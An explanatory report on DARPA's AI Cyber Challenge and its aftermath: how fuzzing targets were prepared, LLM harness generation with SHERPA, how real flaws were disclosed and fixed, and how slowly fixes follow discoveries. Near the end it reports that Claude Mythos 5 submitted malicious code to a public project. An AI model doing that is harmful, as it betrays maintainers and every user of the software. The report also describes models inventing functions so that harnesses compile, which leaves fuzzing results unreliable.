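The finalist systems in the AI Cyber Challenge ran for six days without human help, but people had spent months preparing the software for them to examine. People then spent most of another year dealing with the real flaws the systems found.

### Preparing the targets

The organisers started with a list of open-source projects that matter to critical infrastructure and health care. They then worked with Google's OSS-Fuzz team to add important projects that the fuzzing service did not yet cover, according to Zhang and colleagues. Adding a project means writing a build script that compiles it with sanitizers in a standard container, and supplying at least one harness. A CRS later uses the same script to rebuild the program after each patch. The 24 projects in the scored challenges had 301 harnesses between them.

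The organisers then planted the flaws. A few of the 63 were real ones they had found during preparation or taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz findings.

Between January and March 2025, the organisers tested their own equipment in several internal rounds. They then ran three unscored practice rounds with the teams. Nobody could touch a system during a round, but the teams could repair their systems before the next one. The practice rounds exposed a filename problem that stopped Buttercup, token limits that Atlantis hit and harnesses that used up FuzzingBrain's OpenAI credits.

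The 2016 machines also depended on preparation, since DARPA wrote an operating system, DECREE, for them. A maintainer who runs a CRS on a new project doesn't have a prepared target or six months to rehearse.

### Can a tool write the harnesses?

The five unscored challenges in the 2025 final came without harnesses. One involved FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and another lwIP, a networking library. FuzzingBrain's makers had written one of its 23 patching strategies for such cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests require "full autonomy", meaning that systems would write harnesses and handle unfamiliar build systems themselves.

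In August 2025 the organisers released SHERPA (Security Harness Engineering for Robust Program Analysis), a tool for part of this job. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* describes it as generating harnesses for the places where a program accepts data from an attacker. SHERPA picks such a place in an OSS-Fuzz project, then Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes the harness, compiles it and fixes any errors.

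In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested SHERPA on 85 functions from 29 C projects. To succeed, a harness had to compile, call the right function, run for a minute without crashing and reach new code, among other checks. SHERPA produced nine successful harnesses. A fixed pipeline that gave the model little more than the function's declaration produced between 42 and 50, depending on the model. Adding header files and examples of how the project used the function raised this to between 57 and 67.

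SHERPA's agent often reused an existing harness instead of writing a new one, and it frequently ran out of attempts before fixing build errors. It also spent a lot of time searching the project for information that the fixed pipelines supplied at the start. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHERPA, which its designers built to choose its own targets, and the study used cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Still, the fixed pipelines' large lead is clearer evidence for a fixed order of steps than the results of the patching experiments.

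Another problem with fixed pipelines is that models sometimes make up code to get a harness to compile. To test a function in BIND 9, a widely used domain-name server, a harness had to prepare a buffer with one of the project's own functions. The model lacked that function's details, so it invented a replacement. If a model invents the function under test, the fuzzer tests the invented code instead of the real program. Yang and colleagues found fabricated definitions in more than 10 of 56 harnesses that had passed the usual checks.

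The improved pipeline added a check that rejects fabricated definitions, better tools for searching the code and a step that separates harness mistakes from build problems. In a test on 243 functions, it succeeded within three attempts for 87 per cent of the C functions and 81 per cent of the C++ functions. Its harnesses exposed 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Google (2024) had already reported 26 vulnerabilities found with harnesses that AI had written or improved, including one in OpenSSL.

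These results suggest that a bounded tool can do most of the work of writing a harness. Deciding what the harness should test is harder to automate. Suppose a harness passes a 500-byte title straight to the image program's copying function, which crashes. If the program always checks the length of a real file's title before calling that function, no attacker could cause the crash, and reporting it wastes a maintainer's time.

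FuzzingBrain accepts a harness only if it contains no bugs of its own, uses the library's functions correctly, respects the boundary between public and internal code, and tests something an attacker could reach. The team never lets a language model alone decide whether a harness meets the last two conditions. The team says those decisions depend on knowledge of the project that an experienced reviewer has and a general-purpose model lacks.

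### What happens to a real flaw

Apache Avro is a library that packs data for storage or transmission. FuzzingBrain found that Avro's Java version could crash when a file declared a negative size for a block or a piece of text, and that a small compressed file could expand until it filled the computer's memory. Flaws like these normally go through five steps before users are safe.

1. The finder reproduces the crash and reports it, usually in private so that attackers do not learn of it before there is a fix.
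2. A maintainer decides whether it is a security flaw and reviews any proposed patch.
3. The maintainer merges the patch into the project's code.
4. The project publishes a new release.
5. Other developers update the copy of the library inside their own programs, and users install those updates.

Avro's maintainers merged fixes for all three flaws. But many other programs contain Avro, including some that read data from the messaging system Kafka, and each stays exposed until somebody updates its copy. DARPA's average of 45 minutes per patch does not include any of these five steps.

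### The contest's own discoveries

OpenSSF asked the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges security work for open-source projects, to handle the real flaws from the final. Woeste explains in *Hack to the Future*, OSTIF's May 2026 account, that the security firm Ada Logics tried to reproduce each flaw before anyone reported it. Its engineers confirmed 27 after several rounds of testing. Several reports to maintainers included a patch that a contest system had written.

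Woeste says the systems found many valid issues but gives no total for merged fixes. Maintainers had changed the code and removed some flaws before Ada Logics could report them. Woeste thinks this probably happened because the contest teams gave projects their new harnesses early, and ordinary fuzzing then found the same bugs. OSS-Fuzz had already found another flaw, which the project had left unfixed.

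Other findings were real crashes that the project's own rules did not count as security flaws. The maintainers of Apache POI, for instance, tell users to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so they do not consider it a vulnerability when a document causes one. Programs that use POI have to handle those exceptions.

This may have affected a large share of the contest's real findings. Zhang and colleagues list 25, including nine in PDFBox and four in POI, and Woeste names neither project among those affected. Andrew Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* credits the systems with 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java. Only two of the listed Java flaws were in other projects, so most of those patches were presumably for PDFBox and POI. Woeste suggests that a CRS should read a project's documentation and sort its findings before reporting them.

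Maintainers have good reason to want reports that confirm a flaw and include a patch. Chin and colleagues report that curl ended its bug bounty after AI-written reports of unconfirmed flaws overwhelmed its reviewers. Maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google's valid reports came without patches.

### Adoption after the contest

When DARPA announced the winners, it and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that applied their systems to software used in critical infrastructure. Each finalist could earn up to $200,000. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026, when the scheme ended, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite. DARPA had paid out $830,000.

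The published terms don't quite match that figure. They set a limit of $10,000 per project, so DARPA would have had to make at least 83 payments to reach it. Several teams may have earned money for the same project, or DARPA may in practice have paid for each vulnerability.

Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some did not understand how the systems would work in their environment, while others thought their own staff were enough. Some were interested but could not get permission, which he called the biggest obstacle so far. Trail of Bits had more success examining medical devices with the US health department, but it had to build an entirely new system because device makers' software usually comes without source code.

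The contest systems also needed work before other people could use them. More than half a year after the final, Chin and colleagues found all seven "largely unusable" outside their original teams, although some teams had released versions that ran on a single computer. By May 2026, according to Woeste, Team Atlanta had used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. Maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more. FuzzingBrain's team had found 62, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36.

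People still did part of this work. Chin and colleagues, for example, checked every patch by hand before sending it to a maintainer.

### Finding faster than fixing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing produced many more findings. The Next Web reports that by May 2026, reviewers had confirmed 1,726 of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source projects, but only 97 (about 6 per cent) had a patch. However, maintainers may have received many of the reports only recently.

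VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger after five months. It accepts that AI tools are valuable for finding vulnerabilities, but objects that Anthropic had still published only a small part of its findings and that the published data contained many discrepancies.

Anthropic had acknowledged in May that flaws are harder to fix than to find, calling this a major challenge for cybersecurity. It urged developers to release fixes faster, as some large companies were already doing. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly fixes.

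Those companies own the software and employ the people who repair it. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who have more to review in the same amount of time when discovery speeds up. The contest teams' higher repair rates may be partly because they had fewer findings, since a team with 62 can discuss each one with a maintainer.

### What could a tool take over?

Much of the remaining work has a clear end and a result that someone can check. Other parts involve decisions about someone else's software.

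| Work | What a bounded tool could do | What needs a person's authority or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing software | Rank projects by how widely people use them | Whose software to examine, and who pays |
| Preparing a project | Write the build script and harnesses | Which parts an attacker can really reach |
| Sorting findings | Rerun PoVs, remove duplicates, compare each finding with the project's rules | What the rules should be, and unclear cases |
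| Repairing a flaw | Write a patch and test it | Whether to accept a change in how the program behaves |
| Releasing and installing | Test the update on a copy of the system | When to interrupt a system that people are using |

The division of work between people and machines can change. Once POI's maintainers had written down that exceptions were not vulnerabilities, a tool could apply that rule to thousands of reports. Woeste says developers are already building agents that do this kind of sorting. But the maintainers had to choose the rule, because it determines which problems they will fix and which they leave to POI's users.

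Maintainers have reasons to decide for themselves whether to merge a patch, even though a machine could easily do the merging. A patch that passes every test can still be wrong, and the maintainers have to deal with the consequences. Their review also protects against harmful contributions, such as the malicious code that Claude Mythos 5 submitted to a public project in July 2026.

Installing patches is also difficult for infrastructure operators, who often run customised equipment on which they struggle to test patches, and some of which they cannot patch at all. Carney told Cybersecurity Dive that much of the discussion with these organisations is about the systems' ability to check a patch. A tool that tested an update on a faithful copy of the equipment would remove much of the uncertainty, but the operator would still have to decide when it was safe to stop the real equipment.
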